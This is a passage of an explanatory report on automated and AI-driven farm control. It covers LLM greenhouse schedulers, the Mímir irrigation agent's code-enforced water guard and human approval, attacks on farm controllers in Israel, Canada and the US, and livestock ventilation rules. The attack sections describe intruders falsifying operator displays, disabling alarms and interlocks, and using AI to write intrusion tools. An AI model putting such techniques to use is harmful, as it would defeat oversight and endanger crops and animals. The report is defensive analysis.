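Ding and Feng ran two versions of each campaign. In one, the agent could read temperature, humidity, growth and resource use throughout the season. In the other, it saw only the totals for each finished crop. Every method scored slightly lower with the in-season readings, by €0.30 to €0.76 per square metre, though differences that small could be due to chance.

The language models scheduled their crops in a way that left little opportunity to benefit from the readings. In at least 94% of the campaigns with readings, they planted nothing new until the first round had finished. By then they had the final totals, so the earlier readings could no longer affect what they planted. The models ended a crop early in only one of those campaigns.

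However, poor scheduling can't be the whole explanation, because the optimiser used early readings to choose settings for two compartments in mid-season and also gained nothing. In this simulator, the final totals may contain most of the information an agent needs.

These results also depend heavily on the simulator. Ding and Feng checked its greenhouse model against data from the 2019 Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, and its temperature and humidity errors exceeded the limits they had set in advance. When they assumed more heat exchange through the side walls on 16 of the sites, the optimiser's lead shrank to €2.19 over DeepSeek and €0.90 over GLM, and MiMo beat it by €0.30.

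SlowLab did not test the strongest language models. A year-long campaign cost less than ten US cents in model fees, and Ding and Feng acknowledge that stronger models might behave differently. The results are a reason for caution about using cheap models for this kind of work, but they do not show the limits of what language models can do.

### Irreversible actions and delayed feedback

An agent corrects itself by seeing the result of one action and changing the next. If the result comes quickly and the action is easy to reverse, a mistake does little harm. When Claude turned on Sol's fan, for example, it could see the effect on humidity at the next check and turn the fan off again.

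Watering mistakes are harder to correct because the agent can add water but not remove it. Suppose water takes two hours to reach a soil probe and an agent checks the probe every half hour. It finds the soil dry and gives 200 ml, then gets the same reading at the next three checks and gives another 200 ml each time. By the time the probe responds, the pot has received 800 ml instead of 200. Checking more often would make this worse. A minimum gap of two hours between waterings, enforced outside the model, would prevent it.

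An agent that applies fertiliser may get quick feedback on whether the nutrient reached the soil, but not on whether the crop needed it. In the wheat simulation, the reflection agent saw available potassium rise from 0.138 to 1.284 kg/ha after an application, and the decision agent then avoided a second dose. The effect on yield appeared only at harvest, mixed with the effects of every other action that season. Feedback also did not carry over between seasons, so the agent could not apply the lesson to the next crop.

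In SlowLab, feedback on profit took six months. On day 180 of one campaign, DeepSeek planted a crop and gave it more heat and light to test whether the extra growth would pay. The result arrived on day 360 and showed a loss of €15.58 per square metre, or about €1,500 for the compartment. Ending the crop early would have saved some heating and lighting, but it was too late to plant another. DeepSeek then recommended the settings it had started with. Such a loss provides information in an experiment, but it would reduce a commercial farm's income for the year.

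A real grower can correct more mistakes than a SlowLab agent, because the grower can change the temperature halfway through a crop. But the planting date, the crop variety and anything already in the root zone are still hard or impossible to change.

Human approval is most useful for these irreversible decisions and easiest when they are rare. SlowLab allowed at most 16 plantings a year, so a grower could review every one. In South Dakota, judging by the amounts applied, the language-model system made between 31 and 118 separate irrigations and fertiliser doses over 241 days. That is at most about one every two days, which a person could also review. Sol's eleven waterings a day are too many for meaningful approval, so a limit on the daily volume and a minimum gap between waterings would protect the plant better.

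## Mímir: an irrigation agent that proposes but cannot open the valve

The wheat system's safety guard checked each amount against preset limits, regardless of how much water the soil already held. *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an irrigation agent whose guard calculates a new limit each day from how much more water the soil can hold. A language model proposes an amount of water, but ordinary code sets the final amount. The team tested the agent in simulation, using records from fields in three US states, and it did not control a real valve.

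### From soil reading to command

Mímir makes one decision every 24 hours, in this order:

1. Fixed code describes the soil in millimetres of water. The description includes current storage, field capacity and the wilting point, below which plants can no longer draw water. It also gives the crop's growth stage, ET and forecast rain.
2. The language model proposes an amount of irrigation and gives its reasons.
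3. A soil-water simulator predicts the effect of that amount.
4. The language model revises its proposal in light of the prediction. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat, up to a limit of three rounds.
5. Fixed code simulates several amounts close to the final proposal, along with no irrigation and the largest amount allowed. It picks the one that breaks the fewest physical limits and uses a cost score to settle ties.
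6. Further fixed checks either accept that amount or switch to a fallback.
7. The execution guard cuts the amount to the day's limit if it is higher.

The fallback also takes over if the software can't read the language model's answer. Liu and colleagues don't say how much water the fallback applies, and one that applied none for two weeks could ruin a crop.

In the paper's example, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water, with a wilting point of 10.5 mm and a field capacity of 71.8 mm. The language model first proposes 8 mm of irrigation. The simulator reports that the soil would stay above its lower threshold and that more irrigation would raise the risk of drainage. The model cuts its proposal to 4 mm, then to zero.

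That is a strange result for soil with only 9.2 mm of water left above the wilting point, less than two and a half days' supply at the crop's current use of 3.8 mm a day. The drainage warning is also hard to explain, because the soil has room for more than 40 mm of water. A simple rule that irrigates once the crop has used half its available water would have started at about 41 mm. Liu and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, but it shows how a 24-hour simulation can make waiting look safe when the harm is two or three days away.

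### How the guard sets its limit

The guard calculates the largest irrigation allowed that day, I_max, as follows:

I_max = max(0, field capacity − storage − expected retained rain)

Suppose field capacity is 150 mm, the soil holds 110 mm and the forecast is for 20 mm of rain. A fixed formula counts 19.4 mm of that rain as retained by the soil. The limit is 150 − 110 − 19.4 = 20.6 mm, so the guard would cut a 35 mm irrigation to 20.6 mm and leave a 12 mm irrigation unchanged. If the forecast were for 45 mm of rain, the formula would count 41.8 mm as retained. The limit would then be zero, because 150 − 110 − 41.8 is negative.

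The limit depends on field capacity, which Mímir estimates from the early part of each field's records and then keeps fixed. Trout, Comas and colleagues (2025) found in *Colorado sunflower water use, physiology and productivity dataset* that laboratory measurements did not capture the variation across their field, so they measured field capacity at every monitoring point each season. An estimate 10 mm too high would raise Mímir's limit by up to 10 mm.

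Mímir also assumes a root zone 600 mm deep. Trout and colleagues gave the root depth of their sunflowers as 100 mm when the plants emerged and 1,350 mm when the leaves fully covered the ground. Mímir's limit would allow water to sink far below the roots of seedlings, and it would count water below 600 mm as lost even though mature sunflowers could still use it.

### What the agent can learn between seasons

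Software looks for patterns that recur during a season, such as the simulator repeatedly correcting the same kind of proposal. It can turn such a pattern into a short written principle, with the conditions in which it applies, any exceptions and the supporting evidence. For example, a principle might be to use smaller irrigations when rain is likely. The language model receives these principles in its instructions in later seasons. If no pattern recurs often enough, the instructions stay the same.

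These principles can influence only what the model proposes, not its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the soil simulator, the scoring or the guard's limit. A bad principle could therefore lead to poor irrigation, but only within that limit.

Mímir cannot correct its own soil settings. If the field capacity value is wrong, the agent will keep using it until a person changes it, however much water drains away.

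Liu and colleagues also ran Mímir through nine consecutive seasons of the Colorado sunflower records. Its cost score, where lower is better, peaked at 272.15 in the fifth season and was lower afterwards. The agent did not get steadily worse, but the results don't show that it improved from year to year.

### Results on past field data

The main test used potato records from Michigan and maize records from Texas and Colorado. Liu and colleagues set aside the first 60% of each record for calibration and training, then compared the controllers on the rest. A retrospective test cannot observe how a crop would have responded to different watering, so a soil-water model calculated the consequences. The cost score was:

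cost = (a × irrigation) + (b × dry-soil stress) + (c × runoff) + (d × leaching)

Stress measures how far the soil is below a threshold and for how long, so a 10 mm shortage lasting two days counts twice as much as one lasting a day. Leaching is water that drains below the root zone. The weights a, b, c and d were the same for every controller, but the paper doesn't give their values, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from dry soil and how much from water use. The score does not measure money or yield.

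| Controller | Cost | Irrigation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mímir | 100.94 | 2.58 |
| 50% depletion rule | 134.33 | 10.58 |
| ET replacement | 440.74 | 12.70 |
| Replayed historical irrigation | 790.51 | 5.32 |
| DRLIC | 924.47 | 0.35 |

The 50% depletion rule refills the soil towards field capacity once the crop has used half the available water. It achieved 95% of Mímir's improvement over the historical schedules but used about four times as much water as Mímir.

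The historical score is weak evidence of how ordinary farmers irrigate. The Colorado maize records come from an experiment in limited irrigation. *The Bushland, Texas, maize evapotranspiration, growth, and yield dataset Collection* (Evett, Marek and colleagues, 2025) reports that some irrigation at the Texas site was also deliberately less than the crop needed. Replaying such schedules would produce crop stress that the researchers intended. Liu and colleagues don't say which plots they replayed.

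DRLIC, the almond controller, used the least water and had the highest cost, presumably because it left the soil too dry. But in its original field test, an ET rule took over whenever the soil was about to become too dry. In this comparison DRLIC applied 0.35 mm of irrigation, against 12.70 mm for ET replacement, which suggests that this version lacked that rule or rarely triggered it.

The irrigation figures cannot be season totals, although the paper defines irrigation as a sum over the season. *Implementation of an in-field IoT system for precision irrigation management* (Dong, Werling and colleagues, 2024) describes a Michigan corn field that received 200 to 280 mm of irrigation, usually 25 to 32 mm at a time. *Irrigation Management Effects on Crop Water Productivity for Maize Production* (2021) reports irrigations of 19 to 32 mm about twice a week at the Texas site in 2018. The historical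 figure of 5.32 mm is less than a single irrigation at either site.

A daily average would be closer to the historical figure, but ET replacement would then have applied 12.70 mm a day, about twice what a crop typically uses. Liu and colleagues don't state what period the figures cover. If it is the same for every controller, Mímir used 51% less water than the historical schedules, but the figures don't show how many millimetres a farm would save in a season.

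The results also don't show how much the language model contributes. Liu and colleagues describe a version that searches for the best amount using only the simulator, but they don't report its score. Larger language models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, which suggests that much of the performance comes from the code around them.

### What happened when parts were removed

Liu and colleagues also removed one part of Mímir at a time.

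| Part removed | Cost with it | Cost without it | Irrigation with it (mm) | Irrigation without it (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 | 3.40 | 4.41 |
| Checking and revising proposals | 109.1 | 180.5 | 2.47 | 3.19 |
| Execution guard | 147.2 | 259.9 | Not given | About the same |
| Simulator | 149.5 | 730.5 | 3.29 | 0.45 |

Each row of the table uses a different part of the data, which is why the complete system's cost is 103.0 in one row and 149.5 in another. Only the two costs in the same row can be compared fairly. A guard against overwatering is needed more often in wet weeks than in dry ones, so its measured benefit could depend heavily on the weeks chosen. The table therefore doesn't show that the simulator matters more than the guard.

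Without the simulator, irrigation fell by 86% and the cost rose almost fivefold, most likely because the system no longer predicted shortages and let the soil dry out. A guard that only sets an upper limit could not have prevented this.

Removing the guard raised the cost by 77% but barely changed average irrigation. This suggests that the guard mainly stops a few very harmful irrigations.

### When the guard and the agent share a probe

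The guard is separate from the language model, but both rely on the same estimate of soil water. Mímir multiplies the moisture reading by the 600 mm root depth, so a probe that reads 0.03 m³/m³ too dry makes storage look 18 mm lower than it is, as in the almond example.

In the earlier case, where the soil contains 110 mm of water and the correct limit is 20.6 mm, this error would lower the storage estimate to 92 mm and raise the limit to 38.6 mm. If the system selected 35 mm, the guard would allow all of it. After 19.4 mm of retained rain and 5 mm of ET, the soil would have 9.4 mm more than it could hold, and 94 m³ per hectare would drain away. The simulator would predict no drainage, because it would start from the same false 92 mm.

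If the limit should have been zero, the error raises it by less than 18 mm. With 45 mm of rain forecast, for example, the limit would rise from zero to 16.2 mm.

A stuck probe is more dangerous. If its reading stays at 110 mm and no rain is forecast, the guard will allow 40 mm every day, or 280 mm in a week, however much water has already gone in. The cost score would probably keep the system from using the whole allowance, but the guard is meant for cases where the rest of the system is wrong.

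Liu and colleagues mention water-balance checks and a watchdog on the device, but they don't explain how these work or test Mímir with a faulty sensor. The Texas records also came from research-grade probes, which Evett and colleagues calibrated to a typical error of 0.01 or less. Farm probes are often less accurate. Dong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Mímir, found that their calibrated low-cost probes read 0.02 too dry on average in loamy sand. This error was within their accuracy target, but it would raise Mímir's limit by up to 12 mm.

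If the probe reads too wet, the guard can itself cause harm. An 18 mm error in that direction would reduce the limit in the same example from 20.6 to 2.6 mm, so the guard would block most of the water even if the language model correctly proposed 20 mm.

### Flow totals, a second probe and a fixed cap

A flow meter on the irrigation pipe provides evidence that doesn't depend on the soil probe. If the meter records 40 mm a day and the soil reading never changes, the probe is probably stuck or the water is going somewhere else.

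A constant error takes longer to detect because the reading still rises and falls normally. Suppose the probe reads 18 mm too dry, there is no rain, and the system applies the full limit every day. Once the soil is full, the system will still apply 18 mm a day to a crop that uses 5 mm. After a week, the meter will show 126 mm of irrigation, but the crop's use, estimated from weather station data, will be only 35 mm. The other 91 mm must have drained away.

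A meter also shows whether the equipment delivered the amount the software set. *An Embedded Industrial Irrigation System with Weather-Integrated Intelligent Scheduling*, the radish trial, calculated pump times from an assumed flow rate and never measured the water, so there is no way to know how much the plants received. Its software planned about 8 to 11 times the calculated crop need at each watering. Trout and colleagues found that their meters were still accurate to within 3% after eight years.

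The system could also compare two probes in the root zone, as in acid dosing. If the second probe is instead placed at or below the bottom of the root zone, a rise in moisture there means that water is escaping, and a constant sensor error does not hide the rise. In a Michigan blueberry field, Dong and colleagues used deep probes to detect overwatering and recommended cutting each irrigation from 60 to 40 minutes. Plants on the reduced schedule yielded 722 g each, compared with 552 g on the old one. A deep probe detects the problem only after some water has been lost, so it is mainly useful for reducing the next irrigation.

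A fixed cap works without any soil reading. For a crop that uses 5 mm a day, a cap of 40 mm a week would cover the normal need and limit watering with a stuck probe to 40 mm instead of 280 mm. The farmer would have to raise the cap in a heatwave.

The cap needs to apply to the total over a day or week, not just to each run. The radish controller limits each pump run to 30 minutes, but at its assumed flow rate, a single run of that length would still put about 240 mm of water on one small zone. Its watchdog is more useful. The circuit board that switches the pumps turns them off if it loses contact with the main computer for 15 seconds.

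None of these limits prevents underwatering. To do that, the system could keep a separate daily water balance from metered irrigation, rain and ET. If the balance showed a shortage while the probe still indicated wet soil, the system could alert the farmer and apply a small amount of water if nobody responded.

### Where a farmer would come in

In Mímir's code, the "Farmer" is the language model in its role of proposing irrigation, not a person. The design gives final authority to code and includes no step for human approval.

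Rudolph (2026), in *MSU scientists developing tools that help farmers improve irrigation, energy efficiency*, describes two already available phone apps from Younsuk Dong, one of Mímir's developers, that recommend irrigation and leave the decision to the grower. One has more than 450 users and covers about 60,000 acres. The other shows a maximum recommended irrigation, which Dong and colleagues calculate in almost the same way as Mímir's limit, by subtracting current soil water from field capacity. A grower who has just seen standing water in the field can ignore the app's maximum, but the paper on Mímir describes no way for anyone to override Mímir's limit.

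Dong and colleagues have also used this calculation to open valves automatically in a tomato field. The automatic plots used 30% less water than the farmer's usual schedule, with no significant difference in marketable tomatoes. The field evidence is therefore better for this simple rule than for the language-model agent.

Because Mímir makes only one decision a day, a farmer could approve every irrigation without delaying it much. If the farmer started approving without checking, the system could require approval only when the amount was unusually large or when the probe and flow meter disagreed. The farmer should also set the weekly cap and be able to exceed the guard's daily limit by hand, in case the probe shows the soil as wetter than it is.

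Between seasons, the farmer could review any new principles before the agent used them, and add knowledge that the sensors don't provide. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* suggests that such knowledge can greatly improve yields. Agents managing a whole soybean season in its test environment fell 34% short of the human reference yield without expert guidance, but only 7% short with it. But Mímir treats its principles as suggestions, so a firm rule, such as never irrigating a waterlogged corner of the field, belongs in the guard.

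## Attacks on farm controllers in Israel, Canada and the United States

A faulty probe can mislead Mímir's guard by accident, but an intruder who reaches a farm's controller can deliberately change setpoints, switch off alarms or alter the readings on the screen. The attacks described below hit ordinary controllers, not AI, and caused little reported damage. They matter for AI because its commands usually pass through the same kind of controller.

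### Irrigation in northern Israel, April 2023

On Sunday 9 April 2023, irrigation controllers in northern Israel displayed the message "You have been hacked, Down with Israel". JNS's *Cyber attack shutters Galilee farm water controllers* (2023) quotes Ofer Barnea, chief executive of the Upper Galilee Agriculture Company, as saying that a warning had arrived two days earlier. SecurityWeek's *Irrigation Systems in Israel Disrupted by Hacker Attacks on ICS* reports that Israel's National Cyber Directorate had told farms to disable remote connections to their controllers. Some farmers did so and switched to manual operation, but the attackers disabled controllers on farms that had stayed connected.

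The government then told the affected farmers to secure their systems and irrigate by hand. It said in a statement that day that irrigation was continuing as normal, and none of the reports mentions lost crops.

Reports of the attack's size differ. The official statement refers to "about 10 farmers", Barnea counted seven controllers, and SecurityWeek gives roughly a dozen farms. Barnea may have counted only one company's area, and a farm can have more than one controller, so about ten farms is a reasonable summary.

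Other details are also uncertain. In *A cyber attack hit the water controllers for irrigating fields*, Paganini (2023) writes that experts needed the whole day to restore the systems, but quotes a passage that mentions only Sunday morning. Paganini also says that a sewage company operated the farm controllers, while the Jerusalem Post's *Cyber attack leaves irrigation systems in Upper Galilee dysfunctional* lists that company's systems as a separate target.

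Michael Langer of the security company Radiflow told SecurityWeek that the farms had probably left their controllers exposed to the internet with default passwords. Disconnecting therefore seems to have worked, although nobody published how many farms did it. But a disconnected controller can't receive new commands from a cloud platform, so it needs a stored schedule or a person to open the valves.

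### A grain dryer in Canada, October 2025

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (29 October 2025) described an attack on a grain-drying silo on a Canadian farm. The intruder manipulated the temperature and humidity, which could have been unsafe "if not caught on time". Too much heat can start a fire in a grain dryer, and grain that stays damp can spoil.

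In a later bulletin, based on information up to 23 January 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security attributed the attack to a pro-Russia non-state group and found no evidence of damage. Neither document gives the size or duration of the changes, or explains whether a person, an alarm or the dryer's own limits prevented harm.

The bulletin is probably more reliable, because it also corrects what appears to be another of the alert's cases. The alert describes an intruder who manipulated a fuel-tank gauge and set off false alarms, while the bulletin describes an intruder who could view an airport's fuel-gauging system but not control it.

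The Canadian attack was harder to notice than the Israeli one, because a dryer or greenhouse given the wrong setpoint keeps running normally, whereas a disabled controller displaying a slogan has obviously failed.

### Warnings and attacks in the United States

Evidence of attacks on American farms is weaker. According to *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), a summary by the US intelligence centre CTIIC, a pro-Russia group claimed on Telegram that it had attacked two US dairies in November 2023. CTIIC calls this a claim in one place and states it as fact in another. SecurityWeek notes that such groups often exaggerate.

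The evidence of damage is firmer in food processing. The Justice Department blames a pro-Russia group for a November 2024 attack that ruined thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak at a Los Angeles meat plant.

The most recent official warning that names agriculture is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 19 August by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA. It concerns a widely used family of PLCs and lists food and agriculture among the six sectors that attackers targeted most. It doesn't give the number of farms targeted or describe an incident on one.

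The agencies think the attackers were studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. The attackers used AI to write programs for breaking into controllers, and disguised these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write such programs. That could make small farms more attractive targets, since an attacker no longer needs to be an expert in their equipment.

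Siemens responded that it had detected no increase in attacks and no previously unknown weaknesses in its products, according to Fox Business' *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure*. This is compatible with the advisory, which describes preparation for attacks using weaknesses that were already public.

### Attacks on controllers and attacks on AI models

In the Siemens case, attackers used AI to target ordinary controllers. The reports on the Israeli and Canadian farms also describe attacks on ordinary controllers, and they mention no AI model. An attack on a farm's AI would interfere with what the model learns, the readings it receives or the instructions it follows.

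The distinction is less clear when an AI depends on a controller for its data. If an intruder alters the soil readings that the controller sends to the cloud, the AI will base its plans on false data even though the model itself is unchanged. Making the soil look drier would raise Mímir's daily limit, just as a biased probe would.

An intruder could also take over an account on an AI platform and send harmful setpoints through a controller that is working properly. The controller could not tell these from the AI's usual commands, so it would need its own limits. Such an attack could be much larger because one platform can serve many farms. Morrison (2026), in *After the freezer hacks*, reports expert warnings that an attack on shared farm technology could seriously disrupt supply chains, although a single incident is unlikely to cause widespread food shortages.

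### When the screen is false

Unlike the attackers in Israel, who announced themselves on the screen, a group linked to Iran has since changed the data on operators' screens to hide what equipment is doing. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and four other US bodies, describes the group's attacks on PLCs since at least March 2026. The group also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators.

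At one site, the altered program kept the rest of the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The advisory lists victims in government, water and energy, but none in agriculture. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces how one Iran-linked group moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the finding that the group could alter the values operators saw. Unit 42's account of the damage relies partly on official reports, so it is not fully independent confirmation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes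 that Unit 42 does not claim any water became unsafe.

A false display would defeat most of the human oversight on an automated farm. In the earlier acid-dosing example, the stuck probe showed pH 6.5, which a grower could have noticed was different from the setpoint of 5.8. A false display could show pH 5.8, a normal EC and a matching reading from a second probe while the water was at pH 3. A grower supervising the system would see no reason to stop it, and a grower approving each command would be no safer, because both would be relying on the same false readings.

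A manual override on the same screen may also fail, since the attackers in the US cases sometimes stopped operators from controlling the equipment as well as monitoring it. The strawberry farm in Paraguay had a better override, a physical switch at the pump that let the farmer take over.

### Gauges and limits outside the controller

A gauge can expose a false display only if its reading doesn't pass through the controller. A second soil probe wired to the same controller can catch a broken sensor, but an intruder could falsify both readings. Limits must also be set where an intruder can't change them remotely. Examples for common farm equipment follow.

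| Equipment | Independent gauge | Local limit |
|---|---|---|
| Field irrigation | Mechanical water meter on the pipe | Separate timer that cuts power to the pump after a maximum daily run |
| Acid dosing | Handheld pH meter, used on water from a dripper | Acid pump too small to cause a dangerous overdose |
| Greenhouse heating | Thermometer with its own display | Separate thermostat that cuts the heating if the air gets too hot |
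| Storage tank | Transparent tube showing the water level | Float valve that closes when the tank is full |

Someone has to read the gauge while there is still time to act. Checking a water meter once a day is enough for most field soil. A daily pH check would be far too slow to catch a runaway acid dose, so the small pump is the more important protection against that. Greenhouse air also needs a separate high-temperature alarm.

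An execution guard inside the PLC is weaker than one on a separate device because an intruder may be able to rewrite the guard. The August 2026 advisory lists manipulation of safety interlocks among the possible consequences of an attack. In January 2024, an intruder tampered with pumps and alarms at two Texas water facilities, and water ran past the shutoff levels and overfilled storage tanks. A float valve with no connection to the control system might have prevented the overfilling. CTIIC recommends independent physical safety systems for utilities, and the same reasoning applies to farms.

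Some PLCs have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program. The FBI, CISA and their partners recommend leaving it in the "run" position, but only after checking the program, because the switch would also lock in any malicious change. They also recommend keeping backups offline and checking them before restoring them. The switch may not protect setpoints that the AI needs to change every few minutes, so the separate limits are still necessary.

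The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers removing equipment from direct internet exposure the most effective defence. Farms can do this and still use cloud-based AI. The US agencies advise putting any necessary remote connection behind a monitored gateway that requires more than a password. Owners who rely on outside contractors do not always know that their controllers are exposed, so they may need to ask the installer whether such a gateway exists. The agencies hold manufacturers ultimately responsible for making products secure by default, and European law is making some of that responsibility a legal duty.

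### How long a farm can irrigate by hand

The Israeli farms seem to have needed manual irrigation only briefly, and the reports don't record how much work it took. How long a farm could keep irrigating by hand depends on its soil, its valves and the number of people available.

The soil determines how soon someone has to start irrigating. In the earlier FAO examples, starting from field capacity, they had about nine days for tomatoes on silt and two for onions on loamy sand. Software that saves water by keeping the soil drier leaves less water in reserve. In DRLIC's almond beds, soil at field capacity would take 12 days to reach the dry limit if the trees used 5 mm a day. If the controller had kept the soil 5 mm above that limit, it would take one day. Almond trees can tolerate some time below the limit, but a more sensitive crop might not. A farm that expects an attack could irrigate early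 to build a reserve, provided the soil has room for the water.

After that, labour is the main constraint. Suppose a farm has 24 blocks of trees and waters each one every third day. Someone has to open and later close eight valves a day. At ten minutes a visit, those 16 visits take 2 hours and 40 minutes, which one person could probably keep up for weeks.

The same routine would be much harder in a greenhouse with crops in rockwool. If the crop uses 6 mm a day and each watering supplies 0.3 mm, every zone needs 20 waterings. With 24 zones, that means opening or closing a valve 960 times a day, which takes 16 hours at one minute each. Four larger waterings of 1.5 mm would reduce this to 3 hours and 12 minutes. The plants would get a less even supply and more water might drain away, but the crop would probably survive a few days of it. A simple mechanical timer could do the job with less work.

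Some systems can't depend on hand operation at all. A nutrient film system, for example, needs a backup pump and power supply. A sunny greenhouse with closed vents would need someone to stay on site to adjust them.

Manual irrigation also requires a pump that can start without the controller and valves that a person can open. DRLIC's valves, for example, need an electrical pulse, so a grower would have to check in advance whether they also open by hand. A printed schedule should give the run time for each zone, because the usual soil readings and forecasts may be unavailable or false.

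Water utilities have shown that switching quickly to manual operation can work. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) reports that when attackers reached a PLC at a US water facility in November 2023, the local authority immediately took the system offline and ran it manually, with no known risk to the water supply. Utilities have trained operators, but on a small farm only one person may know how the pumps and valves work.

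The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to practise their response plans regularly. A farmer could do this by switching off the controller for a day in mild weather and watering every zone by hand. Timing the work would show how many people the farm needs in an emergency, and the farmer could replace any seized valves before summer.

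## Livestock ventilation: rules on alarms, backup and daily checks

EU and UK law requires an alarm and a backup system in any animal house that depends on fans, whereas most greenhouse growers can choose whether to install a separate high-temperature alarm. These rules are older than AI in farming and apply whatever software runs the fans. The failures described below are real accidents and one break-in, and none of the reports mentions AI.

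### How a closed house overheats

Chickens heat the air in their shed day and night. Suppose a shed holds 15 grown birds per square metre and each gives off 10 watts of heat to the air. Together they add 150 watts per square metre, as much as the sun did in the earlier greenhouse example. If the shed has the same heat capacity as that greenhouse and its insulation lets almost no heat out, the air warms by 0.3 °C a minute, or 18 °C in an hour. These values are assumed, and a real shed could warm faster or slower.

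Chickens cool themselves by panting, which evaporates water from their airways. Panting works less well as the air in a closed shed becomes humid. The birds also use up oxygen and breathe out carbon dioxide, while their droppings release ammonia.

### Three ventilation failures

On 26 May 2020, a computer malfunction left a shed of about 50,000 chickens without ventilation at Hose Lodge Farm in the English Midlands. FarmingUK's *Farm fined £44k after malfunctioned shed killed 27,000 chickens* reports that the side air inlets closed during the birds' afternoon rest, but a separate tunnel ventilation system failed to open. The day was warm, and 27,249 birds had died by the time staff got in.

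An alarm sounded only at 37 °C, but council investigators said it should have gone off at 27 °C. At the warming rate assumed above, an alarm at 27 °C would have given staff another 33 minutes. The relief manager had left the site for a break, and the regular manager, who lived there, came to help although he was on leave. The council said the company had too few staff, and that they lacked the training to know what to do in time. A government vet had raised concerns about staffing and the lack of a ventilation plan six months earlier.

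Hudson & Sanders, the company running the shed, admitted four charges under the Animal Welfare Act, according to the BBC's *Firm fined over death of more than 27,000 chickens*. The court fined it £44,000, about £1.61 for each dead bird, and ordered it to pay £12,634.83 in costs. The council's case rested on how the company had cared for the birds and staffed the shed, so the computer fault did not excuse the company.

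In the second case, about 10,000 chickens died in Pine Grove after someone broke into a barn and turned off the fans, according to the Canadian police statement *RCMP investigating break-in that resulted in death of thousands of chickens* (Nova Scotia RCMP, 2026). Police put the break-in at about 9:45 pm on 24 July and received the report at about 9:50 the next morning. CityNews' *Intruder shut off barn's ventilation fans, killing 10,000 chickens* (2026) reports that the first floor reached 37 °C and that the birds on the second floor were unharmed. Workers approaching the barn realised something was wrong when they smelled the carcasses.

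Police ruled out human error, according to CP24's *10,000 chickens dead after break-in at Nova Scotia poultry barn* (2026). They were still investigating in August, according to CP24's *Faulty cord blamed for fire last week at N.S. farm* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an alarm. If the barn had one, nobody came in response for 12 hours. A daily inspection would not have saved the birds, because they could die between an evening visit and one the next morning.

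ARIA, a French government database of accidents, records a case in which a thunderstorm cut the power to a pig house and stopped the ventilation. The backup, an automatic opening in the building, also malfunctioned, and 234 pigs suffocated. The entry doesn't mention an alarm.

### What the EU and UK rules require

*Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) sets minimum standards for farmed animals in the EU. Its rules on automated equipment are short:

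- Someone must inspect all automated or mechanical equipment essential to the animals' health and well-being at least once a day.
- The farm must repair any defect immediately or, if that is impossible, protect the animals in some other way.
- A house that depends on artificial ventilation must have a backup that guarantees enough fresh air if the main system fails.
- The house must also have an alarm that warns of a breakdown, and the farm must test it regularly.

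EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by the end of 1999 and may set stricter rules. An amendment that took effect in December 2019 changed only minor technical details, according to EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1998/58*. Harvey (2026), in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*, describes new welfare plans, but these focus on cages.

English law is more specific than the Directive's "tested regularly". Under *The Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007*, the alarm must work even if the mains power fails. The farm must test the alarm and thoroughly inspect the backup at least every seven days. If an alarm breaks at a random moment, weekly tests will find the fault after three and a half days on average, and monthly tests after about 15.

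Scotland's *General conditions under which farmed animals must be bred or kept* and the *Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2012* also require a backup and an alarm that works without mains power. The Farm Advisory Service's *SMR 13 welfare farmed animals*, a guide for Scottish farmers, gives the same seven-day interval for tests.

The Directive requires farms to provide enough fresh air and lets them choose the equipment. This avoids the problem with EPA's 1987 chemigation notice, whose equipment list became outdated, but farmers have to work out what is sufficient. *Housing, shelter and handling facilities*, a standard from the British farm assurance scheme Red Tractor, gives poultry farms more detail. It requires an alternative power supply that can run all essential electrical systems, an alarm for both high and low temperatures, and records of checks and malfunctions.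 Farms must also test generators weekly "on load", meaning while they power real equipment, which can reveal a generator that starts easily but stalls when the fans switch on.

Even a weekly alarm test could miss the problem at Hose Lodge. If staff check only that the siren sounds, an alarm set to 37 °C will pass. They need to warm the probe and note the temperature at which the alarm goes off.

### How to build a useful alarm

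An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Kieran Keane of Teagasc, Ireland's farm advisory body, writes in *Sound the alarm* that a warning may arrive as a phone call, a text message, an email or just a loud siren on the farm. The outcome, he says, then depends on the person who receives it. He recommends testing every link between the equipment and that person. The table gives an example for a chicken house.

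| Part of the alarm | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that needs action | The air is too hot, or a fan has stopped when it should be running | Messages that people learn to ignore |
| Threshold | 27 °C for grown birds | A warning that comes too late |
| Delay | The air must stay above 27 °C for two minutes | A call every time a reading briefly jumps |
| Named recipient | The person on duty that night | Several people each thinking that someone else will go |
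| Escalation | A call to a second person after three minutes without an answer | One flat phone battery leaving the birds without help |
| Separate power and communications | The alarm's own probe, battery and mobile connection | One fault stopping both the fans and the alarm |

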